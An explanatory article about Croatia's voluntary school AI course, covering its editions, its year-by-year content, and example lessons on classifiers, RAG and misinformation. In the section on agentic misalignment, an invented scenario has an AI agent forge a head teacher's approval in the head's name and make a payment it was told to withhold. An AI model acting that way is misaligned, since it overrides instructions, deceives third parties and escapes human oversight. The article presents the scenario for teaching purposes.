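# Croatia's school curriculum on artificial intelligence

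## What did Croatia announce, and what does it change?

"Artificial Intelligence: From Concept to Application" is a voluntary course on artificial intelligence (AI) for pupils in Croatian primary and secondary schools. The Croatian Academic and Research Network (CARNET), a state body, wrote its curriculum, and schools first taught it in the 2024/25 school year. On 16 February 2026 the national news agency, Hina, reported that the education ministry planned to offer the course in every year group of secondary school from the autumn (*AI to be introduced as elective subject in all secondary school year groups*). Until then, CARNET had recommended it for the second and third of the four year groups.

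"All year groups" means that a secondary school can offer the course to pupils in any year from the first to the fourth. The ministry did not tell Hina that every school would offer it, or that any pupil would have to take it. Two months later, CARNET's *Extended editions of the curriculum "Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) told teachers that the curricula are "neither an obligation nor a limitation" and that they could use whatever suited their classes. The OECD's *AI subject curricula*, an entry in its online register of AI policies, lists the course as non-binding.

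*Navigating the AI Era* (Council of the European Union, 2026), a short note that Croatian officials sent to the other EU governments in May 2026, says that the course ran in secondary grades 2 and 3, "with full coverage of secondary schools planned from the next school year". The quoted words almost certainly refer to adding the other two grades, because they come straight after the mention of grades 2 and 3 and because CARNET's statement from April 2026 is hard to reconcile with any other reading. On their own, they could be mistaken for a promise to reach every school.

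### The schools and their kinds of subject

Croatian children start primary school at about six and stay for eight years. These years are compulsory and free and cover ages 6 to 15, according to Buljan Culej's chapter on Croatia in the encyclopedia for TIMSS 2015, an international test of mathematics and science. Years 5 to 8, when pupils are roughly 11 to 14, correspond to what many countries call lower secondary school, which is why Croatia's note to the EU describes the course as "spanning lower to upper secondary education".

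Pupils attend secondary school from about 15 to 18. They go to a *gimnazija* for general education, a vocational school to prepare for an occupation, or an art school. According to the OECD (2023), 70% of upper-secondary pupils aged 15 to 19 are in vocational programmes. AZVO's *Croatian Education and Training System*, an outline from Croatia's agency for science and higher education, lists vocational programmes of one, two, three and four years, and of five for some health occupations. For a pupil on a three-year programme, "all year groups" therefore means three years.

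The *Zakon o odgoju i obrazovanju u osnovnoj i srednjoj školi* (2008), the law on primary and secondary education, governs teaching in public schools. These schools offer four kinds of subjects and activities, which English translations tend not to distinguish clearly. All pupils take the compulsory subjects. Pupils choose an elective subject (*izborni predmet*) from those on offer, and it becomes part of their regular timetable. Pupils who want to can also take an optional subject (*fakultativni predmet*) in addition to their regular timetable. An extracurricular activity (*izvannastavna aktivnost*) is also voluntary, and the school runs it outside lessons.

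The AI course is an optional subject in secondary schools and an extracurricular activity in primary schools. Hina's English report and CARNET's English pages call the secondary course "elective", the natural translation of *izborni*, which implies a firmer place in the timetable than the course has. The Croatian documents all use *fakultativni*. Although the course is intended to be an optional subject in secondary schools, CARNET allowed them to run it as an extracurricular activity or in another way that fits their circumstances in *Pitanja i odgovori korisnika vezano za javni poziv za sudjelovanje u projektu* (2025), a set of answers to teachers' questions.

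The February 2026 announcement added teaching material but changed less than the headline suggests about when schools may teach the course. CARNET's first secondary edition, *Umjetna inteligencija* (2024), recommended the second and third years but left schools free to teach it in other years, including the first, if their organisation allowed it. That edition covered two years of teaching at 35 hours a year, and pupils who finished both had no further part to take. The course now has a part for each of the four secondary years, each building on the one before.

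### CARNET, BrAIn and the people who wrote the course

CARNET, which answers to the Ministry of Science, Education and Youth, wrote the curriculum as part of BrAIn, a larger project that it leads. According to CARNET's *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Digital Technologies in Education*, the project runs from 1 September 2023 to 1 September 2029 and has a budget of about 16 million euros.

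The curriculum is only one part of BrAIn. CARNET is also building a system that would use data on pupils' achievements to recommend what each pupil should work on. It is working with partners on a long study of how digital technology affects pupils' wellbeing, and CARNET is buying and developing automated tools to manage and defend the network that schools use. Claims about what BrAIn does in Croatian schools are therefore often about these other projects rather than the course.

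CARNET set up working groups to write the curriculum, partly through a public call and partly by direct appointment, and divided each into authors and advisers. Arjana Blažić, whose degree is in teaching English and German, led the group from the first edition on. The 2024 secondary edition had nine authors, including Blažić. Most came from schools, among them several informatics teachers and a school pedagogue (a specialist who supports teachers and pupils). Ivan Biliškov came from the company Codeasy and Melita Milić from the publisher Profil Klett.

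Six of the nine writers stayed on for CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2025), the document for primary years 5 and 6. It also lists three new writers: Snježana Fištrović, a pedagogue at the *gimnazija* in Karlovac; Sanja Pavlović Šijanović, who teaches informatics at the *gimnazija* in Vukovar; and Marin Smiljanić, an AI specialist who co-founded and runs the company Omnisearch. The same nine people then wrote CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2026), the document for secondary years 3 and 4.

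The authors are mainly practitioners, and CARNET's 2024 and 2025 lists give no university affiliation for any of them. The university members of the group are advisers from the Catholic University of Croatia, a partner in BrAIn. Their job was to keep the authors informed about the project's research on technology and children's wellbeing, and for the 2025 document the advisers also passed on the pilot's findings. The state agency for vocational and adult education had an adviser in the group throughout. The OECD credits "academic experts" with helping to design the course, which fits the advisers better than the authors. Its entry is also imprecise in other ways. It gives the title as "From Theory to Practice" and treats primary schools as a future step, though CARNET wrote for them from the start.

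CroAI, Croatia's AI association, was another partner, and Ivan Rimac of CroAI was one of the advisers on the 2025 document. The only outside comment in Hina's February report is from CroAI's executive director, Lorena Barić, whose organisation had helped to shape the course. She welcomed the extension but warned that uneven teaching from school to school could create an "AI gap". CARNET no longer lists CroAI among the partners in the 2026 document.

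### From the first edition to the full set

CARNET meant from the outset to test the course and then rewrite it. The steps were these:

| Date | Step | Years for which CARNET recommended the course |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | First edition | Primary 7–8, secondary 2–3 |
| 2024/25 | Pilot | Primary 7–8, secondary 2–3 |
| September 2025 | Regular teaching begins; new document for primary years 5 and 6 | Primary 5–8, secondary 2–3 |
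| April 2026 | Second, expanded edition | Primary 5–8, secondary 1–2 |
| September 2026 | New document for secondary years 3 and 4 | Primary 5–8, secondary 1–4 |

The first edition consisted of two documents, one for secondary schools and one for primary schools, both titled *Umjetna inteligencija* (CARNET, 2024). The primary school document set out an extracurricular activity lasting two years, with 35 hours in each. CARNET invited teachers to try out both documents. In answers from May 2024, it told them that they did not have to teach both years of the course during the pilot and could put pupils of different ages in one group (CARNET, 2024).

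The pilot ran through the 2024/25 school year. CARNET scheduled both the revision of the curriculum based on the pilot and the start of regular teaching for 2025/26, with regular teaching to continue until the project ends. So for much of that year, secondary schools were teaching the course from a curriculum that CARNET was still revising.

This overlap probably explains why people often mistakenly think the course was still being piloted at the time of the February announcement. Hina itself placed the pilot in 2024/25 and reported that the curriculum was under review after an evaluation. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes a survey after the pilot in which more than 90% of teachers said they would continue the course in 2025/26.

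Official documents have added to the confusion. In their May 2026 note to the Council of the European Union, Croatian officials wrote that the "pilot phase" had involved 240 schools. But 240 is the total number of primary and secondary schools that were teaching the course in February 2026, according to ministry figures reported by Hina. *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Digital Technologies in Education*, a page about BrAIn on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, also gives the figure of 240 schools but does not call them a pilot. Whoever drafted the note most likely applied the old label to the current figure. CARNET's September 2025 answers to teachers probably also confused people, because they still include questions about what a teacher must do during the "experimental" teaching, at least one of them repeated almost word for word from May 2024.

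CARNET announced the second edition on 24 April 2026. It had revised the aims, the learning outcomes (what a pupil should be able to do after a part of the course) and the teaching advice, based on recommendations from teachers in the pilot. At those teachers' request, it also added a separate overview of AI tools for the classroom, with a note that listing a tool does not mean officially endorsing it. The text for secondary years 1 and 2 may have been ready some time earlier, since CARNET dates it to 2025 when citing it in the later document.

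Poslovni dnevnik's *Više umjetne inteligencije u školama* reported that CARNET completed the set on 1 September 2026 by publishing the document for secondary years 3 and 4. The timing was tight, because the ministry had promised all year groups from 2026/27. CARNET was also still recruiting schools and teachers. Juraj Bilić, who leads BrAIn, said in Bug.hr's *Kurikuli o umjetnoj inteligenciji dostupni od 5. razreda osnovne do kraja srednje* that it was important to CARNET that as many of them as possible recognise the opportunity. He would not need to say this if every school had to teach the course.

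### How the secondary course moved down a year

In the first edition, CARNET divided the secondary course into a first and a second "year of learning". Pupils were to take the first part in their second year of secondary school and the second part in their third. First-year and fourth-year pupils had no part of their own.

CARNET revised the existing course for years 2 and 3 to cover years 1 and 2, and wrote a new course for years 3 and 4, rather than keeping the existing course and adding material for years 1 and 4. In its April announcement, it said it wanted a continuous path from the fifth year of primary school to the end of secondary school, with each year's outcomes building on those of the year before. In the new document for years 3 and 4, CARNET writes that the outcomes build on those from years 1 and 2, and that pupils progress from understanding and applying towards analysing,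 evaluating and designing their own solutions. It recommends 35 hours in the third year and 32 in the fourth.

The move leaves a gap for pupils who were already on the course. A pupil who began it in the second year in 2025/26, when the first part was still for second-year pupils, is in the third year in 2026/27. The third-year text now builds on two years of earlier work, but this pupil has done only one. When pupils enter a later part without having done the earlier one, CARNET expects the teacher to adjust to what they know. A school may also use a document in a different year from the one on its cover, so it could teach this pupil the part they missed.

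Another problem is that BrAIn will end before pupils who start the full course in autumn 2026 can finish it. Bug.hr reports that schools and teachers can join until the project closes on 1 September 2029, and CARNET has planned regular teaching up to the day before. A pupil who started secondary school in autumn 2026 and took the course every year would not reach the fourth-year part until 2029/30. A primary pupil who started with the fifth-year part at the same time would have done three of the eight years when the project ends. CARNET has licensed the 2026 document for non-commercial reuse and adaptation, so a school could keep using it after that date, but without the teacher training that BrAIn provides.

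## What do pupils learn about how AI works and how to use it?

Each year of the course has two halves. In Domain A, which is about applying AI and other emerging technologies, pupils learn what AI is, how it depends on data, and how to use it to study and make things. Domain B is about using it responsibly. For each half, CARNET sets learning outcomes, lists topics and terms to cover, and suggests activities. Teachers choose among the outcomes, so a particular class may cover much less than the documents describe.

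### Primary years 5 and 6

The course starts with AI that eleven-year-olds already use. CARNET's year 5 examples in the 2025 document include recommended videos, music and games, automatic captions, camera filters, spelling correction and robot vacuum cleaners. On YouTube and TikTok, for example, software picks the next video based largely on what a viewer has watched, liked or skipped. In the 2024 secondary edition, CARNET expects pupils to recognise AI within the games and social networks they use.

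In a typical year 5 task, pupils keep a diary of their AI use, including unlocking a phone with their face.

By the end of year 5, pupils should be able to name basic concepts such as data, algorithm and chatbot, give everyday examples of AI, study with the help of AI tools, and make simple digital content with them. CARNET adds "with the teacher's help" to three of these four outcomes. Pupils mostly use ready-made prompts (the instructions a user types into an AI tool). They also do a little programming by fitting blocks together on the screen instead of typing code. They can make a quiz or a branching story in which, for example, if the reader opens the door, then the dragon wakes up. In year 6 they add "else", which gives the program another path when the condition is not met.

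Year 6 also introduces data, which much of the later course depends on. Pupils should be able to describe how the amount and quality of data affect an AI tool, and to explain how AI "learns" from data (the quotation marks are CARNET's). In one suggested exercise, they collect pictures of fruit and vegetables and use them to train an image-recognition tool. They vary the number and quality of the pictures, prepare a good set and a bad set, and compare the results. If every apple in the bad set is red, for example, the tool may fail to recognise a green one. The exercise suits twelve-year-olds because they can see this happen without knowing how the model works.

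### Primary years 7 and 8

The course began in year 7 in the 2024 edition, which CARNET has since revised. Pupils learned to recognise AI concepts and tools, adapt ready-made prompts, make simple digital content that solves a problem in their surroundings, and look into new technology.

The key content for year 7 included machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It also included neural networks, layers of simple calculations whose settings change during training, and deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Pupils could learn the history of the field through an escape room, a game in which they solve puzzles to get out.

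In year 8, pupils wrote their own prompts, compared tools for speed, accuracy and reliability, and looked at how AI works with robots and internet-connected devices. CARNET added large language models and computer vision to the key content and suggested that pupils compare the AI in science-fiction films and books with what real systems can do. Building a chatbot was a recommended exercise in both years.

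### Secondary years 1 and 2

In the first part of the 2024 secondary course, which CARNET later reworked for these two years, pupils described how AI developed and where people use it, from industry to farming. They used AI tools to adapt study material to their own needs, and judged whether the tools worked better than other ways of learning. They also made simple apps for everyday life. CARNET suggested that beginners use MIT App Inventor, a tool for building phone apps from blocks of code. Pupils who already knew some programming could use the Python language or an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board.

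In the second, more technical part, pupils explored different machine-learning algorithms and analysed recommendation systems, computer vision, sensors and machine translation. They were to work out how a tool processes data and arrives at a result, and to estimate how far they could rely on it. They then developed more complex applications, including some to control robots. For the last outcome, on careers, each pupil drew up a plan for further study and work.

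### Secondary years 3 and 4

In the 2026 document, CARNET expects third-year pupils to evaluate how society uses AI, assess the quality of data and its effect on a digital solution, design a solution of their own, assess how they use AI in their learning, and analyse what new technology means for education and careers. To assess their own use of AI, pupils can, for example, do a piece of work twice, once alone and once with AI, and compare the results. They are also expected to consider how using AI affects their independent reasoning and creativity.

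Fourth-year pupils evaluate trends in AI, plan how to present and introduce a digital solution in the community, build AI tools into how they learn, and assess how technology affects their personal and professional development. Suggested activities include practising a job interview with a chatbot, pitching an idea in one minute, and studying how much energy and water AI systems use.

The work gets harder as pupils get older. With prompts, for example, they use prepared ones in year 5 and change key words in them in year 6. In the 2024 edition, year 8 pupils wrote prompts from scratch, and pupils in the second part of the secondary course reworked theirs to get better results. In the last year of secondary school, pupils refine prompts to suit a learning goal and then judge how well AI helped them learn.

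The verbs CARNET uses are weaker evidence of progression, because pupils "assess" things from the start. A year 5 pupil assesses whether an AI tool's answer was useful for learning, while a fourth-year secondary pupil assesses whether using AI is justified in a field of human activity, which takes knowledge of that field as well as of AI.

### The technical terms in the last two years

CARNET's list of concepts for secondary years 3 and 4 is up to date and quite demanding. It doesn't define the concepts, so teachers have to decide how deeply to explain each one.

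A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given "The capital of Croatia is", it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, selects a likely one, such as "Zagreb", adds it to the sentence and repeats the process. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. A likely continuation can be false, so the model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a correct one. CARNET also wants pupils to distinguish general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, from specialised ones, and to know that multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text.

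An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, that can take a series of steps towards a goal. If a pupil asks an ordinary chatbot to organise a class trip, it writes a plan. An agent could look up the trains, find that the museum is closed on Mondays, change the date and fill in the booking form. After each step, the model receives the result and selects the next step. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work. For example, one might search for trains while another checks the budget.

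Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents to work from. Software splits the documents into short passages. When a user asks a question, the software searches for the passages that best match it and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer based on them. A school could use RAG to answer questions about its own rulebook, which a general model has probably never processed. RAG reduces invented answers but does not eliminate them. The search may return the wrong passage, the rulebook may be out of date, or the model may misread a correct passage.

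A model card is a short document that describes an AI model for the people who will use or judge it. In year 3, pupils analyse and compare cards for AI tools and make their own. For year 4, CARNET specifies that a card should cover the model's purpose, inputs and outputs, how it works, its limitations and its risks. The list for year 3 also includes explainable AI, meaning methods for showing why a system produced a particular result.

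Training data are the examples from which a model learns. For an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, they are usually pictures labelled with the right category. Third-year pupils learn how to collect data and create a training set. Fourth-year pupils clean and label data and check whether they are representative, meaning similar to the cases the model will be used on. They also learn about generalisation, which is how well a model works on examples outside its training data, and robustness, which is how well it works when conditions change, such as when a photograph is dark or blurred. In one exercise, pupils train and test a model on real data and on synthetic (computer-generated) data, and compare the two.

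Fourth-year pupils also study numerical measures of how well a model works and the types of error it makes, though CARNET does not say which measures. Accuracy, precision and recall are obvious choices for a school because they need only counting and division.

### From a problem at school to a documented prototype

Pupils apply much of this material in outcome A.3.3, for the third year of secondary school, in which they use AI to design a digital solution to a problem from their own surroundings. CARNET divides the outcome into analysing the problem, choosing a suitable way to apply AI, assessing whether the solution works, documenting it, and arguing that AI suits the problem. It recommends that pupils work in teams with separate roles. Possible subjects include organising school activities and supporting pupils with learning difficulties.

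Suppose pupils keep asking the school office the same questions about bus passes, absences and timetable changes. A team of four decides to tackle this. They first ask the secretary to write down every question for a week. Most of the answers turn out to be in documents already on the school's website, but pupils do not read long documents.

The team now has to choose how to use AI. A general chatbot would not have the school's rules, and training a model of their own would take far more data than they have. They choose a chatbot with RAG and load it with the rulebook, the bus timetable and the page on absences. Here they also need outcome A.3.2, on data quality, because the chatbot's answers will be out of date if the documents are.

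They then test the prototype with 20 questions written by classmates who did not help to build it. It answers 15 correctly. Three of the five wrong answers come from last year's bus timetable, which is still on the website. The other two are invented answers to questions that none of the documents cover. The team replaces the timetable and instructs the chatbot to send pupils to the office when it finds no relevant passage. They need new questions for the second test, because with the old ones they would only learn whether they had fixed the mistakes they already knew about.

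The team documents what the chatbot is for, how they built it and what it cannot do. For this chatbot, they should name who will replace the timetable each September and warn pupils not to type in private information. They also have to justify using AI at all. This is the best part of the outcome, because they might conclude that a one-page list of common questions would work nearly as well.

Under outcome A.4.2, a fourth-year class could plan how to introduce the same chatbot, and with what resources and limits. They would also decide in advance how to measure its success, for example by whether the secretary gets fewer questions.

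### Testing an image classifier on 40 pictures

Pupils can return to the year 6 fruit-and-vegetable exercise in the last year of secondary school, this time with numbers. In an example with invented figures, pupils who want to sort the school's waste train a small image classifier to recognise plastic bottles. They test it on 40 new pictures, 10 of plastic bottles and 30 of other waste.

The classifier finds 8 of the 10 bottles and misses 2. It also labels 4 of the 30 other items as bottles, perhaps because they are glass jars. A missed bottle is a false negative, and a jar labelled as a bottle is a false positive. The pupils calculate three measures:

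- Accuracy is the share of all pictures that the classifier gets right: (8 + 26) / 40 = 85%.
- Precision is the share of the pictures it labels as bottles that really show one: 8 / (8 + 4) = 67%.
- Recall is the share of the real bottles that it finds: 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. A classifier that never labelled anything as a bottle would still get 30 of the 40 pictures right, an accuracy of 75%, but its recall would be zero. Which type of error matters more depends on the job. A false positive puts glass in with the plastic, and a false negative sends a bottle to the landfill.

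The pupils then train the classifier again with an unrepresentative set, in which every bottle is clear, undamaged and upright. They test it on the same 40 pictures, which contain five clear, upright bottles and five crushed or coloured ones.

| Result | Varied training pictures | Only clear, upright bottles in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bottles found | 8 | 5 |
| Bottles missed | 2 | 5 |
| Other items labelled as bottles | 4 | 2 |
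| Other items correctly rejected | 26 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 82.5% |
| Precision | 67% | 71% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |

Accuracy hardly changes and precision improves, because the classifier now labels fewer things as bottles, but it misses half of the real ones. The pupils see why when they count the two kinds of bottle separately. The classifier finds 4 of the 5 clear, upright bottles but only 1 of the 5 crushed or coloured ones.

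The pupils would not have noticed this if their test pictures had had as little variety as their training pictures. If all ten test bottles had been clear and upright, the classifier would have found 8 at the same rate of four out of five. With the same 2 false positives, its accuracy would have been 90%, higher than the first classifier's. Pupils who do this exercise learn to ask what was in the test set before they trust an accuracy figure.

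Pupils should also learn to distrust small tests. With only ten pictures of bottles, one picture changes recall by ten percentage points, so they would need many more pictures to be confident about the size of the drop from 80% to 50%.

### What changed after the 2024 edition

In the first edition, the primary and secondary courses overlapped heavily. Seven of the ten Domain A outcomes that CARNET set for primary pupils are worded identically in the secondary document. Pupils in year 7 and pupils three years older were both expected to recognise "concepts of artificial intelligence and emerging technologies" and later to create "complex digital content" with AI. Secondary pupils did harder work towards these outcomes, such as programming robots.

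The later documents avoid this better. The outcomes for secondary years 3 and 4 clearly differ from those in the 2024 edition. The transition from primary year 6 to year 7 needed particular attention in the revision because year 6 pupils now learn to adapt ready-made prompts, which the 2024 edition introduced in year 7.

Data have also become more important in the 2026 document. The 2024 primary course had no Domain A outcome about data, but year 6 now has one, as does the third year of secondary school. The 2024 secondary edition covered data as a list of topics, such as open data and data mining. CARNET now connects data to something pupils build and asks how the quality of the data affects the result.

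The course already covered large language models in 2024, when CARNET included them in both documents. The additions for secondary years 3 and 4 are mostly about what people have built around these models and how to check them: agents, RAG, explainable AI, model cards, synthetic data and measures of error. Domain A for these two years includes little or nothing on robots and machine-learning algorithms, which were both prominent in 2024. CARNET may have kept them in years 1 and 2.

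Domain A in the 2026 document also names no programming language or commercial product. Those names fit better in CARNET's separate overview of tools, because tools change faster than a curriculum can.

### Programming, mathematics and time

A pupil could complete Domain A with very little programming. Programming is part of the key content in primary years 5 and 6, but block-based programming is enough. The 2024 secondary edition included the most programming, with its apps and robots, but CARNET reserved Python and Arduino for pupils who had learned some programming elsewhere. In secondary years 3 and 4, the general aims include developing programming skills, but no outcome requires pupils to write code. They could build the school chatbot with a ready-made tool and still meet every part of A.3.3.

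The course needs even less mathematics. Pupils have to read charts, work with survey data and, in the last year, calculate a few percentages. The outcomes don't require the probability theory, algebra or calculus that explain how a neural network learns. A pupil who wants to develop AI models professionally will have to learn these in other subjects or at university. The course prepares pupils much better to choose an AI system, test it and decide whether to trust its output, which far more people will need to do.

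Time is a bigger problem than difficulty. For the third year of secondary school, CARNET sets eight outcomes across both domains and breaks them down into 34 narrower statements of what pupils should be able to do. With 35 hours of lessons, that is about one hour per statement. A project like the school chatbot would cover several statements at once, but it could easily take eight or ten hours. Explaining agents, RAG and model cards properly would take several more, and Domain B also needs lesson time.

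The full list therefore does not fit the hours if pupils are to do the practical work that CARNET recommends. Classes can cover only a selection, so two pupils who have both taken the third-year course may have learned very different things. One may have built and tested a chatbot with RAG, while the other has only heard the term in a lecture.

The order is awkward because third-year pupils have to judge whether their own solution works, but numerical measures of error do not appear until the fourth year. It would help to teach precision and recall earlier, which the curriculum allows. The classifier exercise would fit into two or three lessons, and pupils could then count errors the same way in whatever they build.

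## What do pupils learn about the risks of AI?

In Domain B, pupils learn to use AI responsibly, mostly by learning what can go wrong. CARNET puts 13 of the 34 learning outcomes for third-year secondary pupils in this half of the course. The 2024 edition shows how the course began for primary years 7 and 8 and the first two years of secondary school, but CARNET has since revised the course, so today's classes may differ.

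### False and manipulated information

In year 5, CARNET introduces pupils to deepfakes (convincing pictures, video or sound of things that never happened) and hallucinations (false statements that an AI tool generates as if they were true). With the teacher's help, pupils correct a generated text by comparing it with their textbook, and discuss whom to tell about offensive content. In year 6, they can investigate whether AI tools help to spread false information through memes and viral jokes. By the third year of secondary school, CARNET expects them to check generated content against several sources and analyse how it affects public opinion.

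"Alternative narrative" is one of the few terms that CARNET defines for the youngest pupils, and its definition needs careful explanation. CARNET describes it as a version of a story that questions the generally accepted one and encourages critical thinking. A conspiracy theory also questions the accepted version, so eleven-year-olds need to hear that such questioning is only useful if they then look at the evidence for both versions.

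For older pupils, CARNET lists lateral reading and, in the fourth year, the SIFT method, but explains neither. Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what others say about whoever is behind it, instead of judging the page by how it looks. SIFT applies the same idea in four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its original context.

Suppose pupils receive a clip in which the mayor announces that their school will close. Before forwarding it, they look up the account that posted it and see that the account is a week old. They search the local news and find nothing, which would be odd if the story were true. They then run a frame through a reverse image search, another tool on CARNET's list, and find the original video, in which the mayor is talking about a swimming pool. None of these checks requires them to spot a flaw in the picture,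 which matters because such flaws get rarer as AI tools improve.

SIFT works less well on a chatbot's answer, which has no author to investigate. Pupils can instead split the answer into separate claims and look each one up. If the chatbot cites a book, they can check in a library catalogue whether the book exists.

### Bias and discrimination

Year 6 pupils should notice prejudice and stereotypes in generated content. The 2024 secondary edition gives the example of an AI tool that assumes a doctor is a man. CARNET also wanted pupils to analyse racial, ethnic, gender and social bias in decisions such as hiring. In the last two years of secondary school, pupils assess how biased algorithms affect fairness and equality and distort the information people find online.

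The doctor example would make a good exercise in Croatian. The English word "doctor" doesn't show the person's sex, but a Croatian translation has to use either *liječnik* or *liječnica*. Pupils could have an AI tool translate twenty sentences about doctors, nurses, engineers and cleaners, and count how often it uses each form for each job.

Bias in hiring is harder to teach because it is less visible. If a company that has mostly hired men trains a model on its past decisions, the model may favour men even after the company deletes the applicants' sex from the data. Hobbies, schools and gaps in employment can reveal much of the same information. Pupils who know this will not accept that a system is fair just because sex was removed from its data.

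### Privacy and identity theft

Pupils study privacy in every year of the course. In year 5, they look at search histories and cookie settings to see the trail they leave online, and learn why they should not enter personal data into AI tools. In year 6, CARNET adds lessons on phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or other data) and asks pupils to check a tool's terms of use to find out what data the tool collects, where the company stores it, who can see it, and whether a child needs a parent's consent.

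Third-year secondary pupils analyse the risks of entering private and sensitive data. Bug.hr highlights identity theft, security checks on AI tools and opting out of having one's data used for training among the topics for the final years.

Many chatbots have a setting that stops the company from training its models on a user's conversations. Pupils could look for it in a tool they use, note how long it took to find, and read what it covers. The setting usually affects only future training, and the company may still store the conversations. It also doesn't affect photos that another company has already copied from a public page. If a pupil has pasted a friend's medical problem into a chatbot, opting out afterwards does little to help, so it is better not to enter such things at all.

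### Over-reliance and emotional effects

For younger pupils, this topic is mainly about screen time. They keep a diary of their activities, and in year 6 they compare their habits with recommendations for balanced use. The 2024 secondary edition was more specific to AI and had pupils analyse the dangers of relying on it too much and losing human contact. For the third year, CARNET now lists dependence on AI tools and the emotional influence of AI, along with the physical and psychological effects of digital technology.

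In the fourth year, pupils can write a personal plan for using AI responsibly. A pupil might decide to write the first draft of every essay alone and ask a chatbot only for comments. After a month, the pupil can check whether they kept to the plan, even in a week with three deadlines.

Attachment to chatbots gets less attention. None of the outcomes for the last two years mentions it. The only social chatbot CARNET names is Snapchat's My AI, which the 2024 edition gives as an example of a tool with limits for children. The curriculum does not mention apps sold as a friend or partner. The Slovak *AI kurikulum 2025* (2025) addresses attachment more directly, aiming for pupils not to attribute human qualities to AI or form an emotional bond with it.

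### Describing AI without human words

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something non-human. CARNET lists it for the third year under digital wellbeing and mental health. For the fourth year, CARNET lists "non-anthropomorphic language" among the risks and challenges, and suggests lectures and workshops on describing AI systems with an emphasis on their technical features. It provides no example sentences or exercises.

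In practice, pupils could rewrite what people commonly say about AI:

| Common wording | More technical wording |
|---|---|
| The chatbot thinks I'm right. | The chatbot generated a reply that agrees with me. |
| It lied about the date. | It generated a false date. |
| The AI rejected her application. | The company used software to reject her application. |

The first rewrite may help pupils avoid treating a chatbot's agreement as a second opinion, since the chatbot may produce an equally fluent reply for the opposite view. The third is perhaps the most useful because it mentions the company again, which shows that someone chose the software and is responsible for the result. Technical wording may also make a chatbot seem less like a friend, though a lonely pupil will probably need more help than that.

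Pupils have to know terms such as "machine learning", "hallucination" and "agent", which are all borrowed from human life, so it would be a mistake to teach them as forbidden words. CARNET itself used such language in the 2024 edition, when it suggested using large language models as a "partner" in learning. A good lesson would let pupils use these words and ask how each one is misleading.

Teachers can also use lessons from the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British education charity. One includes anthropomorphisation as a key term and has two activities that need no computer, followed by discussions (Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Using AI tools responsibly*). In the opening lesson of another unit, pupils analyse the language people use about AI and practise describing it in more technical terms (Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Module 1*).

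### Work, democracy and the environment

The 2024 primary edition already had pupils debate how AI changes jobs and the need for human labour. Fourth-year secondary pupils assess AI's effects on the labour market, democratic values and the distribution of power. Some of the 135 vocational pupils in a pilot survey described by Cedefop were themselves worried about AI replacing human jobs.

On democracy, CARNET suggests case studies of how algorithms decide what people see. Two pupils with different viewing habits could search for the same election topic on one platform and compare lists of the first ten videos each gets. If the lists barely overlap, the pupils have an example of a filter bubble, in which software keeps showing people more of what they already watch. Their report should say that two pupils are too few to prove anything about voters.

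Neither of the 2024 documents covered AI's environmental impact. It is now one possible subject for a lecture or discussion in year 6. In the fourth year of secondary school, pupils assess whether the use of AI is sustainable, considering the energy and resources it consumes.

Pupils could begin studying AI's energy use with their own class. If one chatbot answer takes 0.3 watt-hours of electricity and 25 pupils each ask for 20 answers a day, the class uses 25 × 20 × 0.3 = 150 watt-hours a day, roughly enough to boil a litre and a half of water. This figure leaves out the energy used to train the model, and generating a video can take far more energy than generating a short text. Pupils therefore have to decide what to count, and published estimates tend to disagree on this too. CARNET wants pupils to consider the trade-off between quality, cost and resource use, for example by asking whether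 a smaller model would do the job.

### Agentic misalignment

"Agentic misalignment" (*agentska neusklađenost*) appears once, at the end of CARNET's list of risks for the third year of secondary school, right after the autonomy of AI systems. It means an AI agent takes harmful steps that the people who set it to work did not intend and would not have allowed. This can happen without anyone hacking the agent or asking it to do harm.

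Suppose a teacher tells an AI agent with access to the school's e-mail to book a class trip by Friday, but not to pay until the head teacher approves. The head has not replied by Friday afternoon, so the agent writes an approval in the head's name, sends it to the travel company and pays. The agent has completed the task by breaking an instruction, which is a different kind of failure from misreading a timetable or inventing a museum. AI companies have recorded similar behaviour in tests of their own models.

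It makes sense to teach this in the third year because pupils learn about agents in Domain A at the same time. Most of what they learn about false information is how to read an answer carefully before using it, which does not help when the agent has already sent the message. Pupils need to think beforehand about what the agent can access, which steps it may take alone, and whether anyone can undo them. In this case, the agent should not have been able to send e-mails as the head teacher or pay without a code from a person.

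The story also tests whether pupils can describe an agent's actions without making claims about what it felt. They could say that the agent sent a false approval and paid, rather than that it deceived the travel company because it was desperate to finish. The damage is equally serious under either description.

CARNET gives teachers almost no guidance on agentic misalignment. It does not define the term, none of the 13 Domain B statements for the third year mentions it, and no suggested activity deals with it by name. The topic does not come up again in the fourth year. A teacher who has never heard the term could easily skip it or explain it as a robot rebellion like those in films. Including it was still a good decision, because it gives an interested teacher a reason to look it up.

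### Human oversight

The curriculum gives much more attention to human oversight, starting in year 5, when pupils learn that a person should check AI-generated content before publishing or sharing it. CARNET calls human oversight one of the foundations of AI literacy, the knowledge and judgement people need to understand, use and question AI systems. By the fourth year of secondary school, pupils should be able to argue why oversight and personal responsibility matter when people use AI to help make decisions.

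For an eleven-year-old, human oversight of AI means comparing its answer with a textbook. For a bank, hospital or school that uses AI, it means that someone can understand what the system is doing, correct or reject its result, and stop it if necessary. That person needs enough time, knowledge and authority to do so.

A person who only clicks "approve" provides very little oversight. An official who has to confirm 200 AI recommendations in an hour has 18 seconds for each, and will probably stop reading closely after the first hundred correct ones. Pupils could try this by checking a long list of AI-generated answers under a time limit, with a few errors planted near the end, and counting the errors they missed.

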